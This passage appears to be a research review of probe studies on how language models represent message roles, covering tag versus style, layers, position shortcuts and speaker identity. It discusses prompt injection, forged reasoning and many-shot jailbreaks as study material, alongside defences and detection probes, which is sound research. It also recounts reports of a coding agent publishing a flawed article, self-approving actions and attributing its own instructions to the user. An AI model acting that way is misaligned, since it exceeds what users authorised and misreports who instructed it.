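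Training experiments by Edelman and colleagues are consistent with this. Qwen3.5-27B initially failed completely on both misleading content and imitation markers in the question-answering test. They trained one copy to resist misleading content and another to resist imitation markers, and each did very well on new examples of the kind it was trained on. But training on imitation markers gave no protection against misleading content, and training on misleading content gave very little protection against imitation markers. In the latter case, accuracy rose to 36.2% on a few kinds of marker and did not improve on the format that Qwen itself uses. The routes by which content and structure influence the answer must therefore be at least partly separate. They could still lead to one shared feature, because training could weaken one route without changing the other route or the feature. The result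 counts against the stronger claim that a model cannot learn to discount one cue without also discounting the other.

The direct test is to train a probe to predict tags while style varies, as suggested earlier for conversations with the wrong tags. In the two-coordinate example, the direction (1, 0) now performs badly, because every passage in a reasoning style adds 0.6 whatever its tag. The direction (0.8, −0.6) does better because it gives 0.8 for the tag and 0 for style, since 0.6 × 0.8 and 0.8 × 0.6 cancel. Training on Ye and colleagues' neutral passages does not favor this direction.

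If such a probe succeeded on new conversations, the single-feature claim would be wrong at that layer. If its balanced accuracy stayed near 20%, which is chance for five roles, the claim would be much stronger, though the layer might still encode the tag nonlinearly. A matching probe trained to predict style while the tags vary would test whether style is also encoded separately.

Existing probes come close to this test but do not provide it. Edelman and colleagues trained probes on artificial conversations made of random tokens. Each conversation contains many messages with different roles, whereas Ye and colleagues wrap one passage at a time. The new probes detected tool text that imitates a user better than the best of more than 100 versions closer to the original design. This result confirms, with probes trained only on meaningless text, that imitation moves activations in the same direction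 as real tags. But random tokens have no style, so these probes had no more opportunity than the original ones to learn to ignore style.

In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) reports that linear probes on four open models identified the source format of a text, such as system, user or memory, with 97.5% to 100% balanced accuracy. Accuracy fell to chance when the role markers and delimiters were removed, the opposite of the result in the tomato conversation. The probes were already close to perfect before the first layer, which suggests that they relied largely on position and formatting. Leong also planned a crossed-probe test for a more abstract representation of source, but the test stopped at a preliminary check and gave no interpretable result.

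The wrong-tag experiments give some reason to expect that a probe trained on varied styles would succeed. In all four models, the same words had a higher average Toolness inside tool tags, so the activations for conversational text contain at least some information about the tag. It is still unknown how reliably a probe could recover the tag from a single token.

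## Which layers carry role information

A word's activation contains no information about its role tag until attention copies it there, and a probe can detect that information in later layers only if it stays readable. The same word can therefore get different role scores at different layers.

### From the tag to the word

A probe trained before the first layer can't learn to tell roles apart from Ye and colleagues' passages, so it gives every role a score of 20%. Edelman and colleagues proved that two layers are enough to copy the role from the tag, but trained models seem to use more.

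Role information in the activation for a word in the middle of a prompt no longer matters after the last layer. The model uses that activation only to predict the next word, which the prompt already contains. For the word's role to affect the reply, attention must pass it to later tokens in the last layer or earlier.

In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) traced the simpler distinction between instructions and data through the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned the model on prompts with special tokens around the instructions and around the data. They then trained a probe at each layer to tell instruction tokens from data tokens, using prompts in which individual words don't reveal the answer. The probes could reliably separate the two only after several layers. The same was true of the original model before fine-tuning, which suggests that the probes rely on the surrounding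 text as well as the markers.

The researchers also tested two designs that put the distinction into each token's starting vector. Their own design rotates the vectors of data tokens. Its probe accuracy started at 100% and remained the highest of all the models they compared. An older design, which adds a learned vector to data tokens, also started at 100% but fell to about the level of the ordinary model in later layers, probably because what those layers add overlaps with the original signal or outweighs it. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, suspected a similar weakening and designed a model that adds the signal again at every layer.

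### Role scores from layer to layer

For the four models in their wrong-tag experiment, Ye and colleagues trained a separate probe at each layer and measured the average Userness of user text and the average Assistantness of replies with the correct tags, with no tags, and with everything wrongly placed inside tool tags. The curve for wrongly tagged text stays close to the curve for correctly tagged text, and the curve for untagged text often lies between them. According to the researchers, style affects these scores more than tags do from the early layers through the last.

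We would expect this order if tags and style both contribute to the probe's weighted sums. Suppose the only roles are "user" and "tool", and a passage's style makes the sum for "user" 3 higher than the sum for "tool". A user tag adds 1 to this difference and a tool tag subtracts 1. Userness is then 98% with the correct tag, 95% with no tag and 88% with the wrong tag.

Ye and colleagues' conclusion that the tag's influence vanishes as the model processes the text is too strong. If it vanished, the three curves would coincide, and the researchers describe the tags as weak offsets when they explain why the untagged curve lies in the middle. Even merged curves wouldn't show that the influence had vanished. If style contributed 6 instead of 3 at a deeper layer and the tags' contribution stayed the same, Userness would be 99.9%, 99.8% and 99.3%, and the curves would appear to merge on a graph.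 Plotting the difference between the weighted sums at each layer would distinguish a fading tag from a growing style signal.

It is not very surprising that style dominates in the early layers, since much of a passage's style is in the words themselves, such as the "The" without a leading space that often opens gpt-oss's reasoning, and a word's identity is in its vector from the start. Information about the tag has to come from another token, possibly hundreds of tokens back. As with the middle-layer results, a model that kept tags and style in separate directions could produce the same curves.

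Some evidence suggests that the channel a text arrives through still matters deep in a model. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026) describes probes that detect adversarial content in chat messages and in the tool channel, using last-token activations at four layers. When tested on the channel they were trained on, the chat probes were 2 to 12 points more accurate than the tool probes at every layer. Probes did much worse on the other channel, and at layer 64, the deepest of the four, their accuracy was about chance (0.50 from chat to tool and 0.55 from tool to chat). If the model had discarded the channel by then, the probes should have transferred better. But tool descriptions are worded differently from user messages, so this result may come from style instead of tags.

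### Choosing a layer

Ye and colleagues report results from a middle layer by default because earlier research found that activations there typically carry the most information about meaning. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) summarises the usual account, in which lower layers handle syntax, middle layers build up meaning and the final layers prepare the output. On this view, researchers should compare layers across models by relative depth. Layer 24 of a 32-layer model does similar work to layer 60 of an 80-layer model, because both are three quarters of the way through.

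The published role probes read activations from near the middle of the model. The middle of gpt-oss-20b is layer 12 of 24. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* uses layer 20 of 40 in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and layer 16 of 30 in Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Zverev and colleagues compared accuracy across layers and chose layer 15 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B for their probe for instruction-like text. In the ordinary fine-tuned model, this probe responded to 12% of data tokens and 39% of the tokens in instructions that the researchers had planted in the data.

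Probes for other properties can end up at quite different depths in the same model. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* also adapts two probes that look for signs of an attack:

| What the probe predicts | Tokens it reads | Layer in Qwen3.6 | Layer in Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Up to 16 tokens of the untrusted text | 20 (50% depth) | 16 (53%) |
| Whether the prompt contains an injection | Last token of the prompt | 24 (60%) | 20 (67%) |
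| Whether the latest tool result contained an injection | Last token before the reply | 18 (45%) | 10 (33%) |

The layers in the second row had the best accuracy on 170 validation pairs of clean and injected prompts. The three probes had different training data, so the table doesn't show exactly where each property is clearest, but it does show that a layer chosen for one property may not suit another.

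Reporting a single layer also hides how much the result depends on that choice. In gpt-oss-20b, Mogford's figure for reasoning-style text fell from about 87% at layer 8 to about 67% at layer 12, a span of only one sixth of the model. Mogford described the replication as the same effect at a slightly higher magnitude, which fits the layer 8 figure. But the layer 12 figure is lower than both of Ye and colleagues' averages for such text in user messages (79% and 85%), so the replication looks stronger or weaker than the original depending on the layer. The texts also differed, and Mogford acknowledges that part of the gap between styled and plain text came from how the replication's forgeries were written.

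The drop in role scores between layers 8 and 12 could come from a weaker signal in the model or from worse probes. Each layer has a separate probe, and a different penalty setting alone could lower a probe's scores. Publishing each probe's accuracy on neutral text next to its role scores would help to distinguish between these explanations.

Layer numbers also don't specify exactly where within a layer a probe reads activations. A layer consists of an attention step followed by a small neural network, called an MLP, that processes each token separately. The role probes in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* read activations between the two steps, after a normalisation that rescales them, while other probes read the vector after the whole layer. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) compared three such reading points in Llama-3.1-8B, using probes that predict which of two conflicting instructions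 the model will follow. Performance levelled off at layer 10 for the attention output, layer 12 for the MLP output, and layer 11 for the vector after both steps.

Studies may also number their layers differently. Zverev and colleagues use layer 0 for the input embeddings, while programmers often use it for the first transformer layer. Comparing layers by relative depth has limits too, because models differ in how many of their layers use full attention. Qwen3.6 uses it only in every fourth layer, so halfway through the model, a token has had fewer chances to receive information from a distant tag through full attention than it would in a model that uses full attention in every layer.

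For some properties, the choice of layer hardly matters. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes to predict whether an agent's latest tool result contained an injection. The probes' AUROC was between 0.948 and 0.972 at layers 4, 12, 18 and 24. Small neural networks trained on the same layers did slightly worse, at 0.892 to 0.947. Because the scores vary so little across layers, the "best" layer may rank first by chance. However, these probes do not have to identify a role, and they may rely on the wording of attacks, which is available in early layers.

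Probe accuracy can also start near chance and climb with depth even when the model is not gradually working out the property in question. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports such a curve for probes that distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. Balanced accuracy rose steadily and reached 100% at layer 32 of 41, but differences in task format explained the separation entirely, and the model's reasoning did not vary between the three modes. Ye and colleagues' neutral passages guard against this problem during training, but format differences could still affect their curves for real conversations.

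### Whose text it is and which instruction wins

A role score for a word in the system message describes where that word came from. It cannot reflect a conflict with the user's message, because that message comes later and each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The model can choose which instruction to follow only after processing both. Outcome probes, which predict this choice, therefore usually use activations from the last token of the prompt or the first tokens of the reply.

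The two signals may also be clearest at different depths. On Llama-3.1-8B, Zeng's outcome probes improved sharply in the early layers, levelled off around layer 10 of 32 with AUROCs above 0.89, and declined slightly after the peak. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found the peak on gpt-oss-20b at layer 15 of 24, deeper than either layer at which Mogford read role scores. This order would make sense if the model used roles to choose between instructions, since the last token can receive role information only after earlier tokens contain it.

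The evidence for the order is weak, though. Balp-Straffon and colleagues fitted outcome probes to the same Llama-3.1-8B activations with three standard methods, and accuracy peaked at layer 14, 20 or 26 depending on the method. A gap of a few layers between studies could easily come from how the researchers fitted their probes. A better test would measure both signals in the same conversations, with the same kind of probe at every layer.

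The token position matters at least as much as the layer. On gpt-oss-20b and Qwen2.5-7B, Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained outcome probes at the end of the system message and tested them at later positions, and vice versa. Balanced accuracy was between 0.47 and 0.53, about chance. Probes trained and tested at the end of the system message did well, but they cannot have detected a decision about the conflict, because the model had not yet processed the user's conflicting instruction. They probably relied on the kind of system instruction, since models follow some kinds more often than others. A classifier given only the type of conflict, its direction and the phrasing style of each message, and no activations, reached 0.77 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.75 on Qwen2.5-7B.

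## Position and long contexts

A token's position in the context also affects its role score, most clearly for the system role. The system message nearly always comes first in a chat, so a model could learn to treat whatever comes first as system text. Ye and colleagues tested for this because of the puzzling earlier finding that swapping the contents of the system and user messages often leaves a model's behaviour unchanged.

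### Systemness by position

The researchers took 200 conversations from the two public datasets they had used before, removed all the role tags, and shuffled the turns so that the conversations wouldn't all open with a user's question. At token 100 they inserted the standard system prompt of gpt-oss-20b with the correct tags around it. They then averaged Systemness at each position. If Systemness followed the tags, it would jump at token 100.

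Untagged text at the start had a Systemness approaching 100%, although it was only a fragment of a chat, and the score fell almost steadily from there. It did not jump at the tagged system prompt, which scored about 5%, much like the untagged text just before it. When the system prompt came at the start instead, as it usually does, its Systemness still fell rapidly with position.

Style does not explain the 5% score, because the wording and the tag both indicated the system role, unlike in the wrong-tag experiments. Ye and colleagues conclude that position and tags contribute to the same internal representation of role, and that position has the stronger effect.

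The system tag must still raise Systemness in neutral text, because the probes are accurate there even though all five copies of a passage occupy the same positions. If Systemness depended only on position, it would be identical in all five copies, and the probe could not pick out the one tagged as system. The experiment therefore supports only the narrower claim that the tag has little effect after 100 tokens of untagged chat.

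The content of the chat may explain the fall in Systemness. At the first token, a model has almost no evidence about who is speaking, and "system" is a sensible default because conversations normally begin with a system message. As the chat continues, the text sounds more like users and assistants. The five role scores must sum to 1, so Systemness would fall as Userness and Assistantness rose, even in a model that made no use of position. Repeating the experiment with neutral web text in place of the chat would separate the effect of position from the effect of content.

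Unusual activations at the start of the sequence could also contribute. Many language models direct a large share of their attention to the first token or two regardless of the words there, a pattern called an attention sink, and the activations at those positions are often far larger than elsewhere. The probe's training passages all came after a role tag, so it had no examples from the first positions, and a linear probe can give extreme scores to activations unlike those it was trained on. This might explain a Systemness near 100% on the first few tokens, but it doesn't explain a decline over dozens of tokens or the low score of the tagged prompt.

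The position results all come from one model, gpt-oss-20b. Ye and colleagues note that system-prompt training differs a lot between models, and they leave other models to future work. Mogford's replication used the same model and reported no test of position. The system message in gpt-oss is also unusual because it holds mostly fixed settings. A company's own instructions go in the developer message, which the probe has no class for. The position curve therefore provides little evidence about the instructions that matter most when a company deploys gpt-oss.

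### Position as a shortcut in fine-tuned models

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, fine-tuned models to separate system text from user text and found a similar reliance on position. They studied the models' replies, not their activations.

They doubted that existing defences teach models to use roles. To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on OpenAI's instruction hierarchy and gave it system prompts with a rule such as refusing to give specific investment advice. They then added a sentence telling the model to ignore the rule, either in the user message or in the system message. A model that uses roles should refuse in the first case and comply more often in the second. The original model refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user message and 74% when it was in the system message, while the fine-tuned model refused 99.8%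 and 99.2% of the time. Training had apparently taught the model to react to the sentence wherever it appeared.

To prevent this, the researchers kept attacks out of the training data. Each training example had a task in the system message and an ambiguous user message that could be read as either input for the task or a separate request. For example, the system message asks whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user message is "What if humans could live forever?" The correct reply is "Hypothetical", and any discussion of immortality counts as a failure. The training data had about 2,300 such examples, covering 50 tasks.

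The test prompts looked quite different. The system message described a password check, and the user message contained an attack collected from Gandalf or Tensor Trust, two online games in which players try to trick a model. Llama-3-8B resisted at most 10% of any kind of attack before fine-tuning and between 33% and 90% afterward.

Much of this improvement came from a shortcut. When Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's output stayed largely the same. It had learned to treat certain kinds of task, such as checking grammar, as instructions and followed them in either message. Adding swapped examples to the training data, with replies that ignored the user message, removed this cue and raised resistance to between 72% and 96%.

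The improved model also began to follow the attacks when the researchers put general instructions, such as a reminder to be truthful, before the task in the system message. In all of its training examples, the task had come first. They measured this closely with one attack, in which the system message calls for a yes-or-no answer and the user tries to make the reply begin with some other word, such as "apple". The model resisted this attack every time when the task came first, but inserting a few sentences before the task cut the rate to below 50%. The same sentences did much less harm when placed after the task.

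Extra sentences add meaning as well as distance, so Wang and colleagues also varied the distance alone. They first inserted blank filler tokens before the task. In a separate test, they left the text unchanged and altered only the position numbers, which encode each token's place in the sequence, so that the task appeared further from the start. In both cases the model gradually stopped treating the task as a privileged instruction.

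The position-number test is stronger evidence about position than the Systemness curve because it leaves the text unchanged. Researchers could run the same test with a role probe by raising the system prompt's position numbers without moving it, then checking whether Systemness falls. Without such a test, Ye and colleagues overstate their result when they say their curve mechanistically validates Wang and colleagues' hypothesis. The two results are consistent, but Wang and colleagues studied the replies of models fine-tuned on a small artificial dataset, while Ye and colleagues studied the activations of an off-the-shelf model.

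Wang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that models learn this shortcut easily because pretraining already gives them strong ways of marking the first tokens, such as attention sinks, and much less exposure to role tags.

### A gap in the position numbers

The researchers address this by making the boundary between roles easier to detect. If the last system token has position $k$, the first user token normally gets $k+1$. They give it $k+1+d$ instead, where $d$ is a fixed gap, and number the rest of the user message consecutively from there. With $k=8$ and $d=512$, the user message starts at 521 instead of 9. They then fine-tune the model on prompts numbered this way.

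Attention in Llama and Gemma depends on the difference between two tokens' position numbers. The gap puts every user token more than 512 positions away from every system token, while tokens within a short message remain close together. Distance alone then indicates whether two tokens have the same role, and this signal is available at every token in the message. As an alternative, the researchers tried fine-tuning the role tags' vectors, but this had little effect.

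The table shows the share of attacks that Llama-3-8B resisted. The last two columns each make one change to the basic fine-tuning.

| Attack | Original model | Basic fine-tuning | With position gap | With swapped examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarisation | 10% | 90% | 85% | 94% |
| Gandalf, "ignore" | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| Tensor Trust, extracting the prompt | 4% | 33% | 62% | 96% |
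| Tensor Trust, gaining access | 4% | 33% | 37% | 72% |

The gap helped a lot against one of the four kinds of attack, helped slightly against two, and made resistance to the fourth somewhat worse. Better training data helped more than the gap did. On Gemma-2-9B, the gap raised resistance from 70% to 92% against extraction attacks and from 37% to 50% against attacks aimed at gaining access. The Gandalf attacks already failed almost every time without the gap.

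The evidence for the gap is stronger when it is combined with the swapped examples. As more general instructions were added before the task, models trained with both resisted all four kinds of attack better than models without the gap, in both model families. Llama's accuracy on ordinary password checks was slightly lower, at 96% to 97% compared with 98% without the gap. Adding training examples with text before the task also reduced the problem, but Wang and colleagues argue that correcting the data one shortcut at a time could go on indefinitely.

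It's unclear how well a fixed gap would work in long conversations. In a user message of 5,000 tokens, many pairs of tokens are more than 512 positions apart, so a large distance no longer implies a change of role. An agent's context also switches between user, assistant and tool text many times, whereas the experiments had one system message and one user message.

### Drift within a passage

Role scores also change over the course of a single passage. Ye and colleagues placed fabricated reasoning inside user messages in 313 jailbreak attempts on gpt-oss-20b and averaged its CoTness at each position. CoTness began low, rose quickly, and eventually matched or exceeded that of the model's real reasoning. When the same argument was written in plainer language, its CoTness never rose that high.

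One would expect this if evidence from style accumulates, since a token's activations depend only on that token and the text before it. Suppose reasoning and user are the only roles, a user tag puts the probe's weighted sum for "reasoning" 3 below its sum for "user", and every ten tokens of reasoning style raise the "reasoning" sum by 1 relative to the "user" sum. CoTness is then 5% at the start of the forgery, 50% after 30 tokens and 95% after 60. If the plain rewrite adds only 0.3 per ten tokens, its CoTness after 60 tokens is 23%.

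Distance from the user tag can't explain the difference from the plain version, which is in the same kind of message at a similar distance from the tag. Growing distance could also make CoTness rise, though, by weakening the tag's effect.

Because scores drift with position, averages over passages of different lengths are hard to compare. A 30-token command may score lower than a 200-token forgery only because a larger share of its tokens come before the style affects the score. This could explain some of the gap between the Userness of commands hidden in web pages and the higher CoTness of the fabricated reasoning beside them. Plotting scores by position, or comparing only passages of equal length, would avoid the problem.

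Ye and colleagues speculate that the same build-up explains many-shot jailbreaks, in which an attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges where an assistant complies with harmful requests. They did not test this, and their averages cover only the first 200 tokens of each passage. Anil and colleagues, who first described many-shot jailbreaks in 2024, provide some support. They found that a model's activations for the imitation speaker labels came to align with those for the real ones over the course of such a prompt. This result concerns only the labels, and the words between them might behave differently.

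### Agents that take their own words for the user's

Users have reported that coding agents confuse who said what, which might reflect a similar failure late in long sessions. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) describes asking Anthropic's coding agent to list the five worst errors in a draft article. Claude listed them, wrote that they were all intentional and that the article should be deployed, and then published it. When Dwyer objected, Claude replied that he had given the instruction. In another session, Claude asked whether it should re-run an incomplete flight search, then answered its own question as if it were the user, including a thank-you.

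*Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) collects further cases from other users. In one, Claude asked whether it should commit its progress and took the question as approval. In another, it wrote an instruction to shut down a rented GPU server and attributed the instruction to the user.

These cases have two possible causes. Dwyer at first blamed the software around the model, which might have stored Claude's own text as a user message. In that case, the model would have read the role label correctly, but the label would have named the wrong speaker. Ye and colleagues cite the same pattern in Claude as an example of role confusion, in which the text has the correct assistant tags but the model treats it as the user's because it sounds like a user. Screenshots aren't enough to determine the cause, which requires the exact string the model received, including the tags around the disputed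 sentence.

Dwyer later added that people had reported similar problems with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT, so a bug in one program is less likely to explain them all. He also had the impression from readers' comments that the confusions happened as a conversation approached the limit of the context window. Dwyer doesn't give the length of his own sessions, and the people who notice such errors may be those who run agents for a long time.

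Software faults can make a model worse late in a session. Anthropic found that a change to Claude Code on March 26, 2026 deleted Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. This made the model forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. Dwyer's two cases date from January, so this bug didn't cause them.

### Beyond a thousand tokens

No one seems to have directly measured how well a probe can recover roles at ten thousand tokens or more. Ye and colleagues trained their probes on passages of 1,024 tokens, about 1% of the length of a 100,000-token session. Their agent experiments used whole Wikipedia pages, some of which probably run well past the training length, but they don't report scores by position in the context.

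Low probe scores late in a long context could mean that the role information has weakened. In gpt-oss, half of the layers attend only to the previous 128 tokens, so a token farther than that from its role tag can attend to the tag directly only in the other layers, although the tokens in between can pass the information along. The information could also still be present but encoded in a different direction. Activations at token 50,000 may differ systematically from those at token 500, so a probe trained on early tokens could fail on later text even if a new probe would recover the role easily.

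Researchers could distinguish these cases by extending the original design. They would put the same long stretch of unrelated text before each of the five tagged copies of a passage, test the existing probe on the passage, and train a new probe at that position. If only the existing probe failed, the direction would have moved. If both failed, the model would no longer represent the role linearly.

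Depth in the context and distance from the role tag also need separate tests. A short user message at the end of a long session is deep in the context but close to its tag. The last paragraph of a very long web page may be 50,000 tokens from its tag, and a command hidden there is the more worrying case for prompt injection.

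## Telling speakers apart when role tags do not

A chat format has a few roles, but a conversation can involve any number of speakers. When an agent searches a mailbox, one tool result may contain an email thread among four people. When a user pastes in a chatbot's reply and asks for corrections, a model's words are tagged as user text. One speaker can also have several roles, as when a reasoning model writes both its reasoning and its answer.

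Ye and colleagues describe their role probes as measuring "who is speaking". Role and speaker are the same in an ordinary chat, but not in these cases. If a pasted reply kept a high Assistantness, as the replies in the tomato conversation did inside user tags, the score would match the speaker but not the role. Reasoning and answers score high for different roles even though one model wrote both, so there the probe separates roles rather than speakers. A role probe is of little use for the email thread because it has no class for Alice or Bob, and all four correspondents may have a high Userness simply because they write like people.

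### Speakers in call-centre transcripts

Researchers probed language models for speaker identity before chat models with role tags came into use. Kumar, Sundararaman and Vepa (2021), in *What BERT Based Language Models Learn in Spoken Transcripts*, studied BERT and RoBERTa, two models that learn by filling in missing words and don't write replies. They used real calls that software had transcribed with about 18 errors per 100 words. A linear probe was trained to predict from a single utterance whether the speaker was the agent, the customer or the automated phone menu. It had 10,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples, with the three speakers equally common.

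The scores are macro-F1, which combines the share of a speaker's utterances that the probe finds with the share of its guesses for that speaker that are right, then averages over the speakers. Random guessing would score about 33. The probe scored 79.2 on BERT and 78.5 on RoBERTa. It scored 84.0 on a version of RoBERTa with extra training on speech transcripts, including 1,000 hours of the company's own recordings. Training that model itself on the task raised the score only to 85.9.

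These scores don't distinguish recognizing the speaker from recognizing the wording. One of the agent's lines in the study is "you can cancel anytime", which a customer would be unlikely to say. Kumar and colleagues conclude that agents and customers are easy to identify from a transcript. Their probe probably relied on the same kind of cue that lets a role probe recover roles from untagged chat.

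BERT processes a whole utterance at once, whereas a chat model's activations depend only on earlier text. Chat models also have tags for some speakers and write one side of the conversation themselves. Some models now take in sound directly, so they have the voice as a cue, while a text chat provides only names, tags and wording. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) found that probes on one audio model identified known speakers best at layer 6 and much less well in deeper layers.

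### The present speaker and the other speaker

Recent studies of chat models mostly examine how a model keeps one speaker's properties apart from another's. The most detailed, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026), examines Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with each speaker's emotion chosen independently at random. For each of 171 emotions, they then used the activations to derive a separate vector for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose turn it was.

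| | On the human's turn | On the assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The model's emotion vectors depended on whether the emotion belonged to the current speaker or the other speaker, and role made little difference. The vector for an angry human on the human's turn was very similar to the one for an angry assistant on the assistant's turn. Likewise, the vector for an angry human on the assistant's turn matched the one for an angry assistant on the human's turn. The current-speaker and other-speaker vectors were nearly orthogonal, so a human's anger had a different direction on each turn. The pattern was the same when the researchers renamed the two characters "Person 1" and "Person 2".

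That is compatible with the existence of role probes. Sofroniew and colleagues built their original emotion vectors from short stories, subtracting the average over all emotions. If they did the same for the dialogues, the subtraction would have removed anything common to all assistant turns, such as a trace of the assistant tag. A model could therefore have one direction for "this is assistant text" and another for anger in both roles.

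They also looked for a signal that would show a speaker's emotion at every token, even when the speaker was hiding it or discussing something else. A classifier for 15 emotions was 39% to 83% accurate on held-out dialogues, depending on the type of dialogue, against about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages contained little discernible emotion, so the classifier had probably learned quirks of its training data. The model may instead look up a speaker's emotion when it becomes relevant. In 16 test sentences about two people with different emotions, a later mention of one person brought back the signal for that person's emotion, mainly in the later layers.

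Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found a similar arrangement for character traits in Qwen3-32B. The user and the assistant took turns describing invented characters, each with one of 15 traits, such as patience or ambition. The researchers trained a probe to read the traits of all the characters so far from the activations at the end of each sentence. The probe consists of several linear classifiers, called slots, and a router that learns which slot to use for each character at each token. It was 29.2% accurate with one slot, 46.9% with two, and 56.8% with five.

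One slot specialised in the character being described and another in the character described just before. No slot specialised in characters the user had described or in characters the assistant had described. When the user and the assistant each used one turn to describe themselves, the model stored their traits in the same way as those of invented characters.

On a user turn, another slot held characters the user had described earlier, and on an assistant turn it held characters the assistant had described. The model must therefore have some information about which turns belong together. But the turns strictly alternated, so turns with the same role were always an even number of turns apart, and the model could have relied partly on counting. Counting alone does not fully explain the result, since no such slot was clear when the user described all the characters, but a conversation in which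 the user sometimes speaks twice in a row would be a better test. Bogdan and Lindsey warn that the extra slots vary between model families, while the first two appear in all the models they tested.

The model doesn't use all the information in these slots. In a list of characters, a probe can read Alice's trait from the activations for the words about Bob, who comes next. But when the researchers patched those activations to change Alice's trait, the model's answer to whether anyone in the list had that trait hardly changed, because it used the activations for Alice's own words.

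### Whose belief it is

Beliefs are harder to assign to a speaker than traits. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained linear probes on the outputs of individual attention heads in Mistral-7B, using stories whose protagonist may be wrong about something. Probes on many heads could predict what was true given all the information in the story, which the researchers take as the model's own belief. Probes on most heads predicted the protagonist's belief no better than a baseline, though probes on a few heads could predict both. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) used videos of characters in a simple grid world and found that the protagonist's belief could be predicted from many heads in a model that takes video.

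In both studies, the "other" is a character in a story, not a participant in the chat. What the researchers call the model's own belief could also be just a record of the story's facts, which would be the same whoever told it.

In real conversations, what one speaker says can change a probe's reading for another. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a truth probe after a model's first answer, froze it and tracked its reading after the user spoke again. On Qwen2.5-7B, the reading followed the answer the model ended up keeping. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that statements a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. The researchers suggest the model may be playing a part the conversation calls for. A probe for the model's beliefs may therefore respond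 to the views of the character the model is currently writing.

### Text the model wrote itself

The clearest separation of speaker from role tag comes from experiments on whether a model responds differently to its own writing. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct its own answers to 20 prompts, along with answers from four other models. They placed the answers in the assistant turn, in the user turn or outside any chat format, and measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its predictions over many possible next tokens. Entropy was lower on the model's own text in all three formats, so authorship had an effect apart from role, and the assistant turn lowered entropy further.

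The same comparison at successive stages of training suggests how the difference between a model's own text and other text becomes independent of role tags. The base version of OLMo-3 32B showed essentially no difference in entropy between its own text and other models' text. After supervised fine-tuning, its own text had lower entropy, but only in the assistant turn. After further training on preferences between answers, the difference appeared in every format.

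G. and Lindsey also looked at activations, grouping tokens in Llama by how surprising they were and averaging the activations in each group. They then replaced the assistant's turns with ones written by a much smaller Qwen model, keeping the chat format and role tags the same. The directions that tracked surprise in the original and replacement turns were nearly orthogonal. This difference may come from style, because a small model writes differently from a large one. The researchers leave open how the model recognises its own text, and they did not test agents, whose contexts mix the model's words with large amounts of tool output.

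A model may be unable to report a difference in authorship that probes can detect in its activations. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested six open models on German texts by humans and AI systems, including short messages for a group chat. Linear probes separated the two kinds of author well, but the models' own answers did not and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. In pilot tests, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 labelled at most 7% and 14% of their own chat messages as AI-written, respectively. However, classifiers that only counted words and short phrases also separated the authors well, so the probes may have relied on vocabulary.

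A single model can also write as many different characters. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct summarised news articles in the style of 22 personas, from librarian to pirate. The model later received each summary in a user message and had to label it as its own or someone else's. In its default persona, the Assistant, it labelled nearly all the librarian's summaries as its own and almost none of the pirate's. The further a persona's average activation was from the Assistant's, the less often the model, as the Assistant, labelled that persona's summaries as its own (a correlation of −0.88). The persona's style can explain these differences, but the role tag can't, because it never changed.

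Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, compared the Assistant, four roleplay personas and characters in stories, all of which Gemma-3-4B wrote under the same tag. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation into a small number of features, and kept only features that differed between the three settings. At the middle layer, the Assistant shared 44 features with the personas but only 7 with the stories. The features that made the model act more like the Assistant were absent from the stories at that depth, though there were only five in total.

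These two studies found the Assistant to be a special speaker, whereas the emotion and trait studies did not. But the studies measured different things, and a model could store anger the same way for every speaker and still respond differently to text in the Assistant's style.

### The same sentence from different speakers

No one appears to have published a probe for named speakers in text group chats or in transcripts of several AI agents. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) reports the nearest experiment. Kumar and Chopra gave the model the same wrong answer to a trivia question, attributed either to "the verified source" or to the user, who claimed to be a domain expert. They found the average direction in which each attribution shifted the activations, then removed that direction while the model ran and measured how much less often the model gave the wrong answer.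 The results for Qwen3.5-27B, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Direction removed | Wrong answer attributed to source | Wrong answer attributed to user |
|---|---|---|
| Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| Assistant persona | 0.0 | −0.4 |

The two attributions evidently use partly different directions, and the same preference also appeared in two other models. But the notes differ in more than the speaker, since one says "verified" and the other "pretty sure", and only the user's note is in the first person. Kumar and Chopra acknowledge that a related comparison, in which they steer between the two attributions, doesn't isolate speaker identity.

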